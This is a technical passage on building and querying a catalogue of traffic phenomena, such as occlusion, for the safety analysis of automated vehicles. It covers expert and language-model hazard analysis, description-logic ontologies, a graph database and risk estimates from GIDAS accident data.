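Occlusion does not fit neatly into this scheme. It should first appear with idealised sensors, because a car with perfect perception would know about the child behind the van, but VVM included it in the first round. This makes sense because people cannot see through vans either, so the first round covered human traffic rather than perfect perception in the strict sense. Even a car that knew about the child would have to allow for the child stepping out without seeing the car.

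VVM's later database reflects this by treating people as a kind of sensor. In March 2022 it contained 299 phenomena, with the following numbers labelled as relevant to each form of perception:

| Form of perception | Idealised | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 16 | 31 |
| Camera | 32 | 35 |
| Lidar | 28 | 22 |
| Radar | 21 | 22 |
| Algorithm | – | 23 |

One phenomenon can have several labels, so adding the figures does not give the total number of phenomena. The column for real technology does not reliably indicate how many weaknesses real sensors have, because each new product may add some.

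### The first 166 candidates and their weaknesses

VVM's first round produced 166 candidates relevant to human traffic. Neurohr gave this number in May 2021, about two years after the project began. *Leveraging the GIDAS Database for the Criticality Analysis of Automated Driving Systems* (Babisch et al., 2023) describes the list as an initial natural-language catalogue of factors that the experts hypothesised were associated with higher criticality. Babisch and colleagues later found a way to search accident records for 116 of these factors.

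The 2023 review does not say who took part in the first round, how many sessions they needed or how many candidates each technique contributed. The composition of the group matters. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues from professional experience rather than measurement that five experienced engineers analysing the same system will construct five different fault trees. Experts can agree closely on a narrower task. In *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), pairs of safety engineers checking existing hazard analyses agreed about 90% of the time before any discussion, but they had trained together on the definitions and did not have to produce the analyses themselves.

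Eleven people from the German Aerospace Center, Bosch and ZF wrote VVM's review. If the workshop participants had similar backgrounds, they probably knew more about sensors than about how wheelchair users get past a blocked pavement. Westhofen and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier traffic ontologies, which they say represent the particular views of their authors and sources.

Memory is another source of bias. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1970s that people judge events to be more frequent when examples come to mind easily. An expert who once investigated a spectacular accident may propose several variants of it and overlook a common but less memorable factor. This distorts a ranking more than a list, because a factor needs only one mention to be listed. VVM's list includes unspectacular entries, such as a small distance to another road user,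 so its experts did not think only of dramatic cases.

Some entries overlap. The entries that the project later estimated to have the highest accident risk include both "degraded road quality" and "bad road surface", and both "small distance" and "small distance to TP" (traffic participant). The two road entries seem to mean much the same thing. A small distance to a traffic participant is a special case of a small distance, and the experts may have wanted both. Because of such overlaps, the 166 entries are not all separate dangers.

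Brainstorming also has no built-in stopping rule, since a group may stop producing ideas because it is tired or because it has exhausted the subject. Sensor-related phenomena were added afterwards, so the growth from 166 to 299 entries does not show that the first group stopped too early. A better check would be to ask a second group for proposals without showing it the list, and count how many are new.

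### Language models as a source of candidates

Engineers have begun to use language models for hazard analysis. Unlike human experts, the models can work through every layer and guide word without fatigue. Siddique summarises several early studies. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of the responses they collected. Qi and colleagues tested four models on HAZOP and judged between 19% and 37% of the resulting scenarios to be semantically valid. Charalampidou and colleagues found that about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 proposed needed expert correction.

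Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They tested models on real STPA analyses made by engineers and report high accuracy. The figures are not directly comparable, since a response can be useful in part and still need correction, and newer models have replaced ChatGPT-4.

Wu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison with nine models, including GPT-5.5. They collected 3,000 cases from industrial hazard analyses under ISO 26262, all about a car that accelerates or applies torque unintentionally. Each case specifies the road layout, weather, visibility, speeds and other road users. They gave the models three worked examples and asked them to describe the hazardous event, name the people at risk and classify the risk. Another language model scored the descriptions against the engineers' answers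 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a sample of 180 outputs, its scores correlated strongly with those of certified engineers.

With the worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 at naming the people at risk. But the best score for linking the hazardous event to the scenario through a plausible chain of causes was only 0.200. Wu and colleagues found that the models often left out decisive details of the context, but still consider them suitable for exploring hazards under expert supervision. The low score is more worrying for criticality analysis, because the analyst is looking for those details, such as darkness or a parked van, and not just the pedestrian at risk. The models also received the context as input, so the benchmark does not show how well they would generate it without that input.

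The models did even worse at classifying risk. The best macro-F1 score was 0.261, on a measure that weights every risk class equally and gives 1 for perfect answers. Asking the models to write out their reasoning did not help overall, and it raised the share of safety-relevant cases that they wrongly placed in the lowest class from 14.9% to 41.0%. An analyst should therefore not let a model discard candidates as harmless.

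To address omissions, Tetteh and colleagues built the list of questions into their STPA tool. The tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Models from five vendors produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Dividing a system into more controllers and commands creates more slots, so a longer list is not necessarily more thorough.

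Differences in wording again made the lists hard to compare. An early version of the tool matched entries by their identifiers and reported 100% disagreement when models had used different names for the same controller. Matching by shared words worked better, but it still gave agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than a comparison by meaning. Counting "new" candidates from a second model or a second group of experts could likewise overestimate how much that source adds, if some of them are existing candidates in different words.

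Simulation can test some proposals without an expert. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), language models describe scenes with triggering conditions such as occlusion, clutter or a narrow passage, and software turns the descriptions into simulator layouts. If the navigation software violates a safety limit, the framework flags the scene as a previously unknown unsafe scenario. The result applies to the navigation software tested, and a simplified layout of objects will not reveal problems such as sun glare in a camera.

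How analysts use a model may matter as much as its quality. Siddique expects experts who read a model's list first to adopt its categories and doubt hazards that it omits. Siddique also assumes, without measurements, that they would spend 60 to 70% of their effort checking its entries. In an experiment from another field that Siddique cites, Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants and found that AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the system's abilities.

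As an invented example, suppose an expert working alone finds 60% of the relevant phenomena, a model finds 40%, and their omissions are independent. Together, the two lists contain 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 76% of the phenomena. If the expert reads the model's list first and then finds only 30% independently, the combined total falls to 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%, slightly less than the expert would have found alone.

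Siddique therefore proposes that experts and the model work separately and that a lead analyst merge the results. Alternatively, the experts can finish their list first and then use the model to look for gaps. In both arrangements, the model's omissions are not independent of the experts' omissions. Models learn largely from published text, so they are likely to miss many of the same things as experts who have read the same accident reports and standards.

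## Wording, ordering and storing the catalogue

Collecting candidate phenomena from traffic codes, scenario lists and experts produces several overlapping lists in free text. The analyst has to settle what each entry means before anyone can count the entries or search for them in data.

### Why free text is not enough

Experts often describe the same thing in different words. *Entwurf eines Prozesses zur Formalisierung sicherheitsrelevanter Phänomene für das automatisierte Fahren* (Wellßow, 2022), a master's thesis at the University of Oldenburg, gives two examples. "A pedestrian has access to the road" and "a pedestrian is at the road" can describe the same situation, and German has two words for a traffic light, *Ampel* and *Lichtsignalanlage*. If experts add to a list one after another, each has to read all the earlier entries to avoid duplicates, so the effort of checking grows with the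 list.

The same term can also have different meanings, even within VVM's own publications. Heavy rain starts at 10 millimetres per hour in the ontology of Westhofen and colleagues, but at 50 in an example rule in the 2023 review by Neurohr and colleagues. A shower of 20 millimetres per hour is heavy rain only under the first definition, so two analysts using different definitions would report different frequencies of heavy rain from the same weather data.

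Something similar happened with occlusion. For the German accident database GIDAS, analysts translated the natural-language entry directly into database queries, and Neurohr reported occlusion in 2,701 of 12,394 urban accidents (22%). Westhofen and colleagues instead calculated lines of sight in drone recordings and found occlusion in 853 of 1,386 pairings of a car and a pedestrian (62%). Part of the difference arises because GIDAS contains only accidents, while the drone recordings show everyday traffic. But the accident records also depend on what investigators noted and witnesses remembered, whereas the calculation counts every pedestrian who is even partly out of sight. Without a shared definition, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the traffic rather than the wording.

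Numbering the entries solves the problem only if the numbers stay the same. Occlusion is number 131 in the accident list and number 25 in the ontology paper, which lists "occluded pedestrian" as both 157 and 160.

### From recognition to controlled language

Wellßow proposes four steps for turning an observation into an entry that a program can process:

1. Recognise the phenomenon in data or expert knowledge.
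2. Phrase it in a controlled form of ordinary language.
3. Formalise it in logic.
4. Analyse the formal version, for example to find out how it relates to other entries.

The first step usually produces no document. An analyst could still record the scenes and rules that experts judged dangerous before anyone had named the reason, so that later readers can check whether the wording fits the original observation.

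In the second step, the writer uses only words with one fixed meaning, and only one word for each meaning. Wellßow groups the words by how many things they connect. "Blinking" describes a property of one thing, "crosses" connects two, and "hides" connects three, because object A hides object B from object C. The writer can use this grouping to spot incomplete entries. For example, "occluded pedestrian" leaves out the observer, so the writer has to add from whom the pedestrian is hidden.

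Wellßow also sketches a grammar that determines which words can go together. A car, a cyclist or a pedestrian can cross a junction or overtake another road user, and writers can join such statements with "and", "and then" or "and existence of rain". The grammar allows "car overtakes cyclist and existence of rain" but not "rain overtakes junction". It also allows "pedestrian overtakes car", which sounds odd but happens in traffic jams. Wellßow left a grammar for the full vocabulary of traffic to later work.

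### Description logic and reasoners

For the third step, VVM used description logic, a family of formal languages for stating what kinds of things exist and how they are related. A *concept* is a set of things, such as all vehicles. A *role* is a relation between two things, such as "rides". An *individual* is one particular thing, such as the van in a recording. An ontology written in description logic consists of a T-Box, which contains general statements, such as that every parking vehicle is a vehicle with zero speed, and an A-Box, which contains facts about individuals.

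A reasoner is a program that derives what follows from these statements. If the T-Box contains the statements that every lorry is a vehicle and every vehicle is a spatial object, the reasoner adds that every lorry is a spatial object. It can also check whether an individual belongs to a concept, whether one concept includes another, and whether the statements contradict each other. Wellßow's example of a contradiction is an ontology that defines all cars as having five doors but also classifies a three-door Smart as a car.

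Description logic treats missing information as unknown rather than false. In an example from Westhofen and colleagues, a perception system fails to detect someone in a carnival costume, and the reasoner does not infer that nobody is there. This is useful in an open context, but it makes phenomena that consist of an absence harder to find. For instance, the reasoner can recognise a vehicle driving without lights at night only if the data record that the lights are off.

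### A cyclist on a pedestrian crossing

Westhofen and colleagues work through the example of a cyclist who rides over a pedestrian crossing as if cyclists had priority there. The analyst first builds the concepts:

- `Bicyclist ≡ Human ⊓ ∃rides.Bicycle`: a bicyclist is a human who rides a bicycle. Someone pushing a bicycle is therefore not a bicyclist and keeps a pedestrian's priority.
- `Pedestrian_Crossing ≡ ∃has_geometry.(Rectangle ⊓ ∃is_signed_by.StVO_350)`: a pedestrian crossing is anything with a rectangular shape to which German traffic sign 350 applies.

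These definitions cover the things involved but not the course of events. Westhofen and colleagues therefore add a rule that compares two successive scenes. The phenomenon applies to a cyclist under four conditions:

1. In the first scene, the cyclist is on a lane that is not meant for vehicles, such as a pavement.
2. In the next scene, the same cyclist is on a pedestrian crossing.
3. The crossing overlaps a lane for vehicles, and a driver is on that lane.
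4. The paths of the cyclist and the driver's vehicle intersect.

The fourth condition stands in for the legal idea of claiming priority, which no recording shows directly. A program extends the current headings of both road users as straight lines and calculates how long each would take to reach the point where the lines meet. The two times must add up to less than 8 seconds and differ by less than 3. For example, a cyclist 4 metres from that point, riding at 4 metres per second, reaches it in 1 second. A car 25 metres away at 10 metres per second takes 2.5 seconds, so the paths count as intersecting. If the car is 50 metres away, it takes 5 seconds. The times then differ by 4 seconds, so the rule does not apply.

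The rule misses cyclists who turn onto the crossing from the carriageway, because they do not meet the first condition. It also misses cases where the car has already stopped for the cyclist, because a car at zero speed would never reach the meeting point, as the fourth condition requires. Westhofen and colleagues therefore describe the definition as covering only certain aspects of the phenomenon.

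The rule for heavy rain is simpler:

`Rain(r) ∧ has_precipitation_intensity(r, x) ∧ x ≥ 10 ∧ x < 50 → Heavy_Rain(r)`

One rule classifies rain as heavy if its intensity is at least 10 but below 50 millimetres per hour. A second classifies rain above 50 as extremely heavy, and the phenomenon includes both classes. Rain of exactly 50 falls into neither. This gap hardly matters in practice, but stating the rules formally makes it easy to find and correct.

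Some phenomena are too vague to define exactly, so Westhofen and colleagues approximate them from below or above. An under-approximation lists conditions that are sufficient but may not be exhaustive. For example, "misconduct" includes driving without lights at night and the cyclist's behaviour above, but also much that nobody has formalised. An over-approximation includes cases that don't belong. For example, "vulnerable road user with road access" becomes any pedestrian or cyclist within 4 metres of a vehicle lane, even behind a fence. The catalogue should record which kind of approximation an entry uses, because under-approximations lead to missed cases in a data search and over-approximations lead to false alarms.

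### Adding time and space

Occlusion is most dangerous when another event follows it, such as a hidden pedestrian stepping into the lane. Description logic alone expresses such sequences poorly, so analysts use it with calculi, which are sets of relations with rules for combining them.

The computer scientist James Allen's calculus has 13 relations between time intervals, including "before", "meets" (one interval ends exactly when the next begins), "overlaps" and "during". Suppose a van hides a pedestrian during interval *i*. This interval meets interval *j*, in which the pedestrian is visible in the lane, and *j* lies within a rain shower *k*. It follows that it was raining for at least part of *i*, but *i* may have begun before the shower started, at the same moment or afterwards. Westhofen and colleagues point out that the version of description logic they use cannot express a rule like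 this one, which has several possible results.

Wellßow combines two calculi to describe space. RCC8 has eight relations between regions, such as separate, touching and partly overlapping. It can express that a vehicle is on one arm of a junction, but not whether that arm is on the left or the right. The double cross calculus can express this because it describes where a point lies as seen from a second point, facing a third. In Wellßow's example, only one such statement distinguishes turning right from simply driving through a junction. Both calculi describe positions without exact measurements, so they suit a catalogue, whose entries should apply to many junctions.

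Westhofen and colleagues handle the geometry more practically, with ordinary program code. The code calculates whether one outline blocks the view of another and adds the answer to the A-Box as a fact. The reasoner then derives what it can, and the two alternate until no new facts appear. This works for recorded traffic, where every position is known. But when an analyst compares two general definitions, there are no positions to calculate with, so the logic itself has to represent time and space.

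### The A.U.T.O. ontology

VVM's ontology, the Automotive Urban Traffic Ontology (A.U.T.O.), is publicly available and consists of 26 files in OWL 2, a standard web ontology language. It implements the six-layer model. Each layer has a general core, which contains concepts such as "lane", and one or more implementations with specific kinds of lane or sign. Separate modules cover topics that do not belong to a single layer, such as time, geometry, physics, communication and perception. The perception module includes occlusion, which does not fit into any of the six layers.

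*A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing* (2023) notes that a modular approach like this, with sub-ontologies based on the six layers, allows a very detailed description of the environment. The separation also makes the ontology easier to adapt to other countries. The definition of a crossing above depends on a German traffic sign, so an analyst in France would need to implement it differently but could keep the core. The review also describes another solution, in which the ontology stores national rules as individual entries and the vehicle infers from its region which one applies.

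Analysts extend A.U.T.O. as the catalogue grows. To formalise a phenomenon, they first look in A.U.T.O. for the concepts they need. In the cyclist example, Westhofen and colleagues assume that "bicyclist", "pedestrian crossing" and "non-driveable lane" are missing. They add each one and define it using other concepts, which they also add if necessary, until they reach basic concepts such as "human" and "bicycle" that they cannot usefully break down any further. They define these in ordinary language so that different people label data in the same way.

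To find a phenomenon in a data set, an analyst must be able to observe every basic concept it relies on or calculate it from the data. If a recording does not show whether turn signals are on, the analyst cannot search it for phenomena that depend on them. Adding concepts to the ontology as phenomena require them has the advantage that each added concept has a documented purpose. For example, a reader can look up which phenomenon made it necessary to distinguish a bicycle from an electric scooter.

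### Recognising special cases

In VVM's terms, occlusion is an *abstraction* of "occluded pedestrian", which is a *concretisation* of occlusion. Phenomenon A is an abstraction of phenomenon B if every scenario with B also contains A, but not the other way round. Once the entries are defined formally, a reasoner can often find such relations. "Occluded pedestrian" is defined as "an occlusion in which the hidden object is a pedestrian", so it must be a special case of occlusion, whatever the two entries are called. The reasoner would also find that two entries with the same meaning are equivalent, which solves the problem of synonyms.

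Comparison is harder when the phenomena involve a sequence of events, so Wellßow checks the participants, their positions and the time intervals separately. One example compares overtaking a lorry (the general phenomenon) with overtaking a lorry and a cyclist (the special one). The general phenomenon has four participants (the overtaking vehicle, the lorry and two lanes), and the special one has the same four plus the cyclist. Each participant in the general phenomenon must be matched to a different participant of the same or a narrower kind in the special one. Only two of the 120 possible assignments meet this condition, and they differ only in whether the left and right lanes are swapped. Comparing positions is meant to rule out the swapped version.

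The hierarchy prevents double counting. An accident with a hidden pedestrian contains both "occlusion" and "occluded pedestrian", but they describe the same danger. GIDAS analysts corrected for common pairs like this when they counted the phenomena in each accident. A reasoner can also identify phenomena that exclude each other. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of a foggy night and sun glare, which do not need to be tested together.

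A phenomenon's place in the hierarchy does not determine how critical it is. "Occluded lane marking" is a special case of occlusion, but it may be far less critical than the average occlusion. VVM made little use of automatic comparison between entries. Westhofen and colleagues formalised 16 of roughly 300 phenomena and left evaluating such comparisons to future work, while Wellßow tried the method on four phenomena.

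### From a spreadsheet to a graph database

VVM kept the phenomena from its first round in a spreadsheet, which was enough for a list. When the second round added sensor-related phenomena, the project moved to Neo4j, a graph database. Each phenomenon is a node with labels, and links connect related nodes. A user can retrieve the 32 phenomena relevant to an idealised camera with a single query, `MATCH (n:PerfectCamera) RETURN n`.

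Besides their sensor labels, the 299 phenomena in the database on 31 March 2022 had 567 theme tags, or just under two each. The most common were dynamics (111), perception (108), unpredictability (89) and behaviour (75), and the rarest were time (13) and complexity (11). The links were as follows:

| Link | Number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction of | 308 | One phenomenon is more general than another; the database also stores each link in reverse |
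| Ontological classification | 287 | The phenomenon has a place in the six-layer model or its extensions |
| Synergizes with | 283 | Two phenomena reinforce each other |
| Has partial evidence | 36 | Some evidence supports the phenomenon |
| Could lead to | 17 | One phenomenon may cause another |

The catalogue's 299 phenomena have 308 abstraction links between them. A simple tree would have at most 298, so some phenomena must have more than one broader phenomenon directly above them. "Occluded pedestrian", for example, would have two if it belonged to both occlusion and the presence of pedestrians. Because so few phenomena had a formal definition, experts must have entered most of these links by hand, and the links' reliability depends on how well the experts interpreted the names.

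The synergy links are harder to interpret. Wellßow uses "synergy" for three different relations: two phenomena may be more critical together (such as an icy road in a bend), may occur together more often, or one may directly follow from the other. The 299 phenomena form 44,551 pairs, so the 283 links cover less than 1% of them. A missing link may mean that there is no synergy or that nobody has examined the pair.

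Evidence and causes are the least developed part of the catalogue. The 36 evidence links cover at most 12% of the entries. VVM probably knew more than this, because its analysts had already searched GIDAS for 116 phenomena and kept the results in the earlier spreadsheet. Only 17 links suggest a cause, and the project added these later as a first step towards causal relations. In March 2022, most entries were therefore hypotheses that had been sorted and connected but had little recorded support.

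VVM published an export of the database in the same public repository as A.U.T.O. The 2023 review was written 16 months after the March 2022 count but still gives the figures from that count.

### A model entry for occlusion

The table shows what a complete catalogue entry for occlusion could contain. It combines the definition by Westhofen and colleagues with fields needed to address the problems described above. The synergy and possible consequence are proposals that an analyst would still have to test.

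| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Occlusion |
| Earlier numbers | 131 (accident list), 25 (ontology paper) |
| Definition | One or more objects hide another object, wholly or partly, from an observer |
| Roles | Hidden object, hiding objects, observer |
| Formal test | More than 0% of the object's area is out of the observer's sight |
| Place in A.U.T.O. | Perception module |
| Concretisations | Occluded pedestrian, occluded vehicle, occluded traffic infrastructure |
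| Synergy | Intersecting planned paths |
| Could lead to | Strong braking manoeuvre |
| Data needed | Outline, position and height of the objects; position of the observer |
| Evidence | 2,701 of 12,394 urban accidents involving a car (Neurohr, May 2021) |
| Causal relation | Link to the causal graph and the context in which it holds |
| Known limits | The test ignores differences in height |
| Origin and version | Traffic code section or expert session; date and author of the last change |

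The field for known limits prevents a misunderstanding here. The formal test works in two dimensions and treats every opaque object with a height above zero as a complete obstruction, so it would count a standing adult behind a knee-high wall as hidden. The definition in words does not have this flaw, so an analyst who read only the name and definition would misinterpret the search results.

### Choosing the level of detail

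Wellßow's deliberately over-detailed example of a phenomenon is driving on an icy road 2 metres wide at 21:57 while a blue car ahead brakes hard. The time and the car's colour don't add to the danger. Anyone can keep adding such details, so a catalogue that accepts them will never be finished.

Entries that are too specific also lack evidence. Suppose an analyst divides occlusion into 120 special cases, using five kinds of obstruction, four kinds of hidden object, three kinds of weather, and day or night. If the 2,701 accidents with occlusion were spread evenly among them, each case would have about 23. In reality, a few common cases would have hundreds and many others would have none. The analyst could not tell whether the empty cases are harmless or just rare.

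An entry that is too coarse can conceal a danger. In an invented example, 10,000 situations involve occlusion. In 9,000 of them the hidden object is a lane marking, and 1% are critical. In the other 1,000 it is a pedestrian, and 20% are critical. Overall, 290 of the 10,000 situations, or 2.9%, are critical. If 3% of all traffic situations are critical, occlusion as a whole looks harmless, and an analyst might discard it even though hidden pedestrians are dangerous. This could happen with real data, because hidden traffic infrastructure, such as lane markings, was by far the most frequent form of occlusion in the drone recordings. A coarse entry such as "adverse environmental condition" is also of little use to a test engineer, who has to know whether to simulate hail or ice.

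Wellßow recommends keeping entries at two levels, one specific enough to be informative and a more general one above it for broader coverage. For occlusion, the general entry would cover obstructions nobody has thought of yet, and "occluded pedestrian" would supply the detail for analysis and testing. Broad entries also make the catalogue appear complete sooner, because a new observation is more likely to fit an existing entry.

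A special case should have its own entry if its association with criticality, its cause or the appropriate response differs from that of the general phenomenon. A hidden cyclist qualifies because a cyclist emerges faster than a pedestrian and leaves less time to brake, but a change in the colour of the van does not. Differences of degree, such as how much of the pedestrian is out of sight, are better treated as a parameter of one entry. In a simulation, VVM varied the occlusion continuously by moving parked vehicles between 0 and 11 metres away from their closest position to a crossing, without creating a new phenomenon for each distance.

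## Finding phenomena in accident databases

An analyst can use an accident database to check which candidate phenomena were present when people got hurt. Babisch and colleagues searched GIDAS, the German In-Depth Accident Study, for the 166 candidates from VVM's first round. Their results show how often a phenomenon occurs in urban accidents and how severe those accidents are. To tell whether the phenomenon makes an accident more likely, an analyst would also need to know how common it is in ordinary traffic.

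### How GIDAS collects accidents

GIDAS is a joint project of the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) and the car industry's research association, FAT. It began in July 1999, according to BASt's *Accident research*. Teams in Hannover and Dresden investigate accidents in their regions. Each team aims to investigate 1,000 injury accidents a year, as *Statistical and methodological foundations of the GIDAS accident survey system* explains. The sampling plan first selects periods of time and then accidents within them.

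The database now contains more than 42,000 accidents, according to *Crash data analyses*, a page by VUFO, the accident research institute in Dresden. Petzold, Unger and Liers write in *Transfer of Reconstructed Real-World Accident Data into Scenario Catalogues* that it records about 3,500 items per accident. These include the weather, the road markings, whether anything obstructed a road user's view, and the speeds that investigators reconstructed.

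The sample contains too few accidents with slight injuries. According to VUFO, this is because some people see a doctor only hours or days later, when it is too late for the teams to investigate, and because the police notify the teams more reliably when they know that someone is badly hurt. Analysts correct for this by weighting the accidents. In an extract printed by Neurohr and colleagues, one accident with slight injuries has a weight of 1.089 and represents 13.4 accidents in the national statistics, while one with serious injuries has a weight of 0.362 and represents 4.5.

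### From phenomena to database queries

Babisch and colleagues first restricted GIDAS to VVM's operational domain by selecting urban accidents that involved a passenger car. At the time the database held 38,571 accidents, of which 15,417 met these conditions.

They then translated the wording of each candidate directly into SQL, a standard language for searching databases. For occlusion, a query might look like this (the table and column names are invented):

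`SELECT DISTINCT case_id FROM road_users WHERE view_obstructed = 'yes'`

This finds every accident in which something blocked at least one road user's view. Other phenomena have no field of their own. To find "intersecting planned trajectories", an analyst could combine several GIDAS accident-type codes, such as 321 for two road users whose paths cross and 342 for a car and a crossing cyclist.

The results form a matrix with one row per accident and one column per phenomenon. A 1 means the phenomenon was present. A 0 can mean either that it was absent or that the investigators could not tell, because the matrix has no value for "unknown".

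The matrix has only 116 columns, because the other 50 candidates could not be found with the fields in GIDAS. Neurohr and colleagues do not name these 50 in their review. Judging by what investigators can record after a crash, they probably include:

- intentions and misunderstandings, such as a pedestrian who starts to cross and then turns back
- brief events that leave no trace, such as a cyclist disappearing behind a lorry for a moment
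- unusual appearances that matter mainly to a camera, such as a carnival costume
- physical quantities that nobody measured at the time

The friction coefficient belongs to the last group, and Neurohr and colleagues use it as their example of something an analyst cannot recover from existing data. But "Reduced friction on road" appears in the GIDAS results, so the query must have used a substitute, most likely a record of a wet or icy surface.

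### How many accidents the percentages refer to

VVM's documents give three totals for the selected accidents: 12,394 in a May 2021 talk, 12,997 in the poster by Schoenawa and Neurohr, and 15,417 in the 2023 review. The final percentages are based on 12,997. The bars in the review's chart of phenomena per accident add up to this number, and the 2,978 accidents with occlusion are 22.9% of it, the published share. They would be 19.3% of 15,417.

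Weighting probably explains the difference between the two later totals. For each of the three phenomena in the review's table of frequencies, the projected national figure is 12.34 times the count. The two factors attached to each accident in the extract have the same ratio, which suggests that the counts already include the weights. In that case, the analysts searched 15,417 accidents, whose weights add up to 12,997. This is an inference, as the poster describes the 12,997 only as "accident cases".

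The 2021 figures are an earlier version. Since then, the total has risen by 603 and the occlusion count by 277. Additional accidents alone would explain this only if 46% of them involved occlusion, so the analysts probably also changed the query or the weights.

### How often the phenomena occur

| Phenomenon | Accidents | Share | Projected for Germany, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersecting planned trajectories | 7,156 | 55.1% | 88,305 |
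| Occlusion | 2,978 | 22.9% | 36,746 |
| Another road user violates right of way | 2,644 | 20.3% | 32,628 |

Most accidents contain several phenomena. After the analysts removed common overlaps between general and special entries, the median was six per accident, and about 55% of accidents had between four and seven. The matrix records only which phenomena were present. Every accident at a junction counts towards "intersection", for example, even if the junction had nothing to do with it. *Workshop Discussion* (Neurohr, 2021) concludes that accidents have multiple causes, which is plausible but can't be established from these counts alone.

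The queries found no listed phenomenon in 94 accidents (0.7%). Neurohr suggests that these accidents may be irrelevant to automated vehicles or that the list may be incomplete. They are worth reading individually, because the queries cannot find phenomena that are missing from the list. The small number is only weak evidence that the list is nearly complete, since broad entries such as "speed" and "intersection" match a large share of all accidents.

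Four accidents at the other end of the distribution have 16 or 17 phenomena each. One of them, the fatal collision between a car and a pedestrian at a crossing on a rainy night, has 16 and is the only one of the four without occlusion. The analysts evidently did not remove every overlap, so 16 phenomena do not mean 16 separate dangers. The fatal case includes both a road user running a red light and a road user violating right of way, although the first is a case of the second. Another of the four includes both "occluded vehicle" and "occluded intersecting vehicle".

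### Estimating the risk for human drivers

To compare phenomena, Babisch and colleagues estimate how many accidents of a given severity involve each one per billion kilometres. Their formula, which Neurohr and colleagues reproduce, has three factors:

Risk = P(phenomenon) × P(accident | phenomenon) × P(severity | accident, phenomenon)

The first factor is exposure, or how often the phenomenon occurs in traffic. The second stands for controllability and is low if drivers usually cope with the phenomenon. The third is the probability that an accident involving the phenomenon reaches the chosen severity.

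Accident data contain neither of the first two factors, because they include no drives that ended well. However, the product of the two can be rewritten with Bayes' theorem:

P(phenomenon) × P(accident | phenomenon) = P(phenomenon | accident) × P(accident)

Both terms on the right are available. GIDAS supplies the share of accidents with the phenomenon, and the overall accident rate follows from national figures on accidents and distance driven. For occlusion, the calculation is as follows:

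1. Occlusion is present in 22.9% of the selected accidents.
2. Urban Germany has about 826 injury accidents involving a car per billion kilometres. (This rate follows from the published results.)
3. Multiplying the two gives about 189 injury accidents with occlusion per billion kilometres.
4. Of these, 17.2% cause at least one serious injury. This gives about 32.6 per billion kilometres with the unrounded values.
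5. Only 0.21% are fatal, which gives about 0.4.

The last figure is uncertain. After weighting, 0.21% of 2,978 is about six accidents, so one more would raise the estimate by a sixth.

Occlusion ranks eighth by number of injury accidents of any severity. Strong braking by a road user ranks first with 476 per billion kilometres, followed by intersections (457), intersecting planned trajectories (455) and the presence of vulnerable road users with access to the road (373). The order changes with severity. Violations of right of way are involved in fewer injury accidents than occlusion (168 against 189), but in about twice as many fatal ones (0.9 against 0.4).

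Each accident counts once for every phenomenon in it, so the values do not add up to a total risk. The values for the top twenty phenomena sum to about 4,100, five times the overall rate of 826. For the same reason, a car that handled occlusion perfectly would not necessarily avoid all 189 accidents that involve it. Of the 32.6 serious accidents among them, 27.6 also involve intersecting trajectories, and some might have happened even with a clear view.

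The ranking is also weak evidence of what causes accidents. Drivers brake hard when they are already in danger, so strong braking will be common in accidents whatever led to them.

### Which phenomena occur together

Babisch and colleagues also calculated how strongly each pair of phenomena is associated. They used the phi coefficient, a correlation for two yes-or-no variables. It is 0 if the two are independent, 1 if they always occur together, and −1 if exactly one of them is present in every accident. The published counts for occlusion and intersecting trajectories give this table:

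| | Trajectories intersect | Trajectories do not intersect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2,384 | 594 | 2,978 |
| No occlusion | 4,772 | 5,247 | 10,019 |
| Total | 7,156 | 5,841 | 12,997 |

Phi is the difference between the products of the two diagonals, divided by the square root of the product of the four marginal totals:

φ = (2,384 × 5,247 − 594 × 4,772) / √(2,978 × 10,019 × 7,156 × 5,841) ≈ 0.27

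Occlusion and intersecting trajectories occur together in 2,384 accidents, compared with about 1,640 if the two were independent. Trajectories intersect in 80% of the accidents with occlusion and 48% of those without it.

The phi value of 0.27 is more than half the maximum possible for this pair. Occlusion is much less common than intersecting trajectories, so phi would be only 0.49 even if trajectories intersected in every accident with occlusion. An analyst who compares phi values across pairs should therefore check how frequent the phenomena in each pair are.

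With so many accidents, even very weak associations are statistically significant. At the usual 5% level, a phi of about 0.02 is enough. The 116 phenomena also form 6,670 pairs, so more than 300 pairs would be significant by chance even if all the phenomena were unrelated. The size of phi is therefore more informative than its significance.

The association holds among accidents but may not hold in traffic as a whole. A parked van that hides a pedestrian who stays on the pavement rarely leads to an injury, so GIDAS contains few such cases. Occlusion and crossing paths could be unrelated in everyday driving and still appear together in accidents because the combination is dangerous. They could also appear together because they tend to occur in the same places, and phi alone is not enough to separate the two explanations.

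### Why frequency in accidents does not show danger

A phenomenon's presence in a high share of accidents does not by itself show that it is associated with increased criticality. Most urban accidents happen in dry weather because dry weather is common, not because it is dangerous. To judge whether occlusion is associated with increased criticality, an analyst would also need to know how much driving takes place with an obstructed view.

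The following example combines the GIDAS result with three invented values for that exposure. Accident rates are in injury accidents per billion kilometres driven under the stated condition.

| Share of distance driven with occlusion (invented) | Accidents with occlusion | Accidents without occlusion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,890 | 708 | 2.7 |
| 22.9% | 826 | 826 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 473 | 1,062 | 0.4 |

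In all three rows, occlusion is present in 22.9% of accidents and the risk formula gives 189. But driving with an obstructed view is nearly three times as dangerous as driving with a clear view in the first row, equally dangerous in the second, and less dangerous in the third, perhaps because drivers slow down. The formula cannot distinguish these cases because it combines exposure and controllability into one number.

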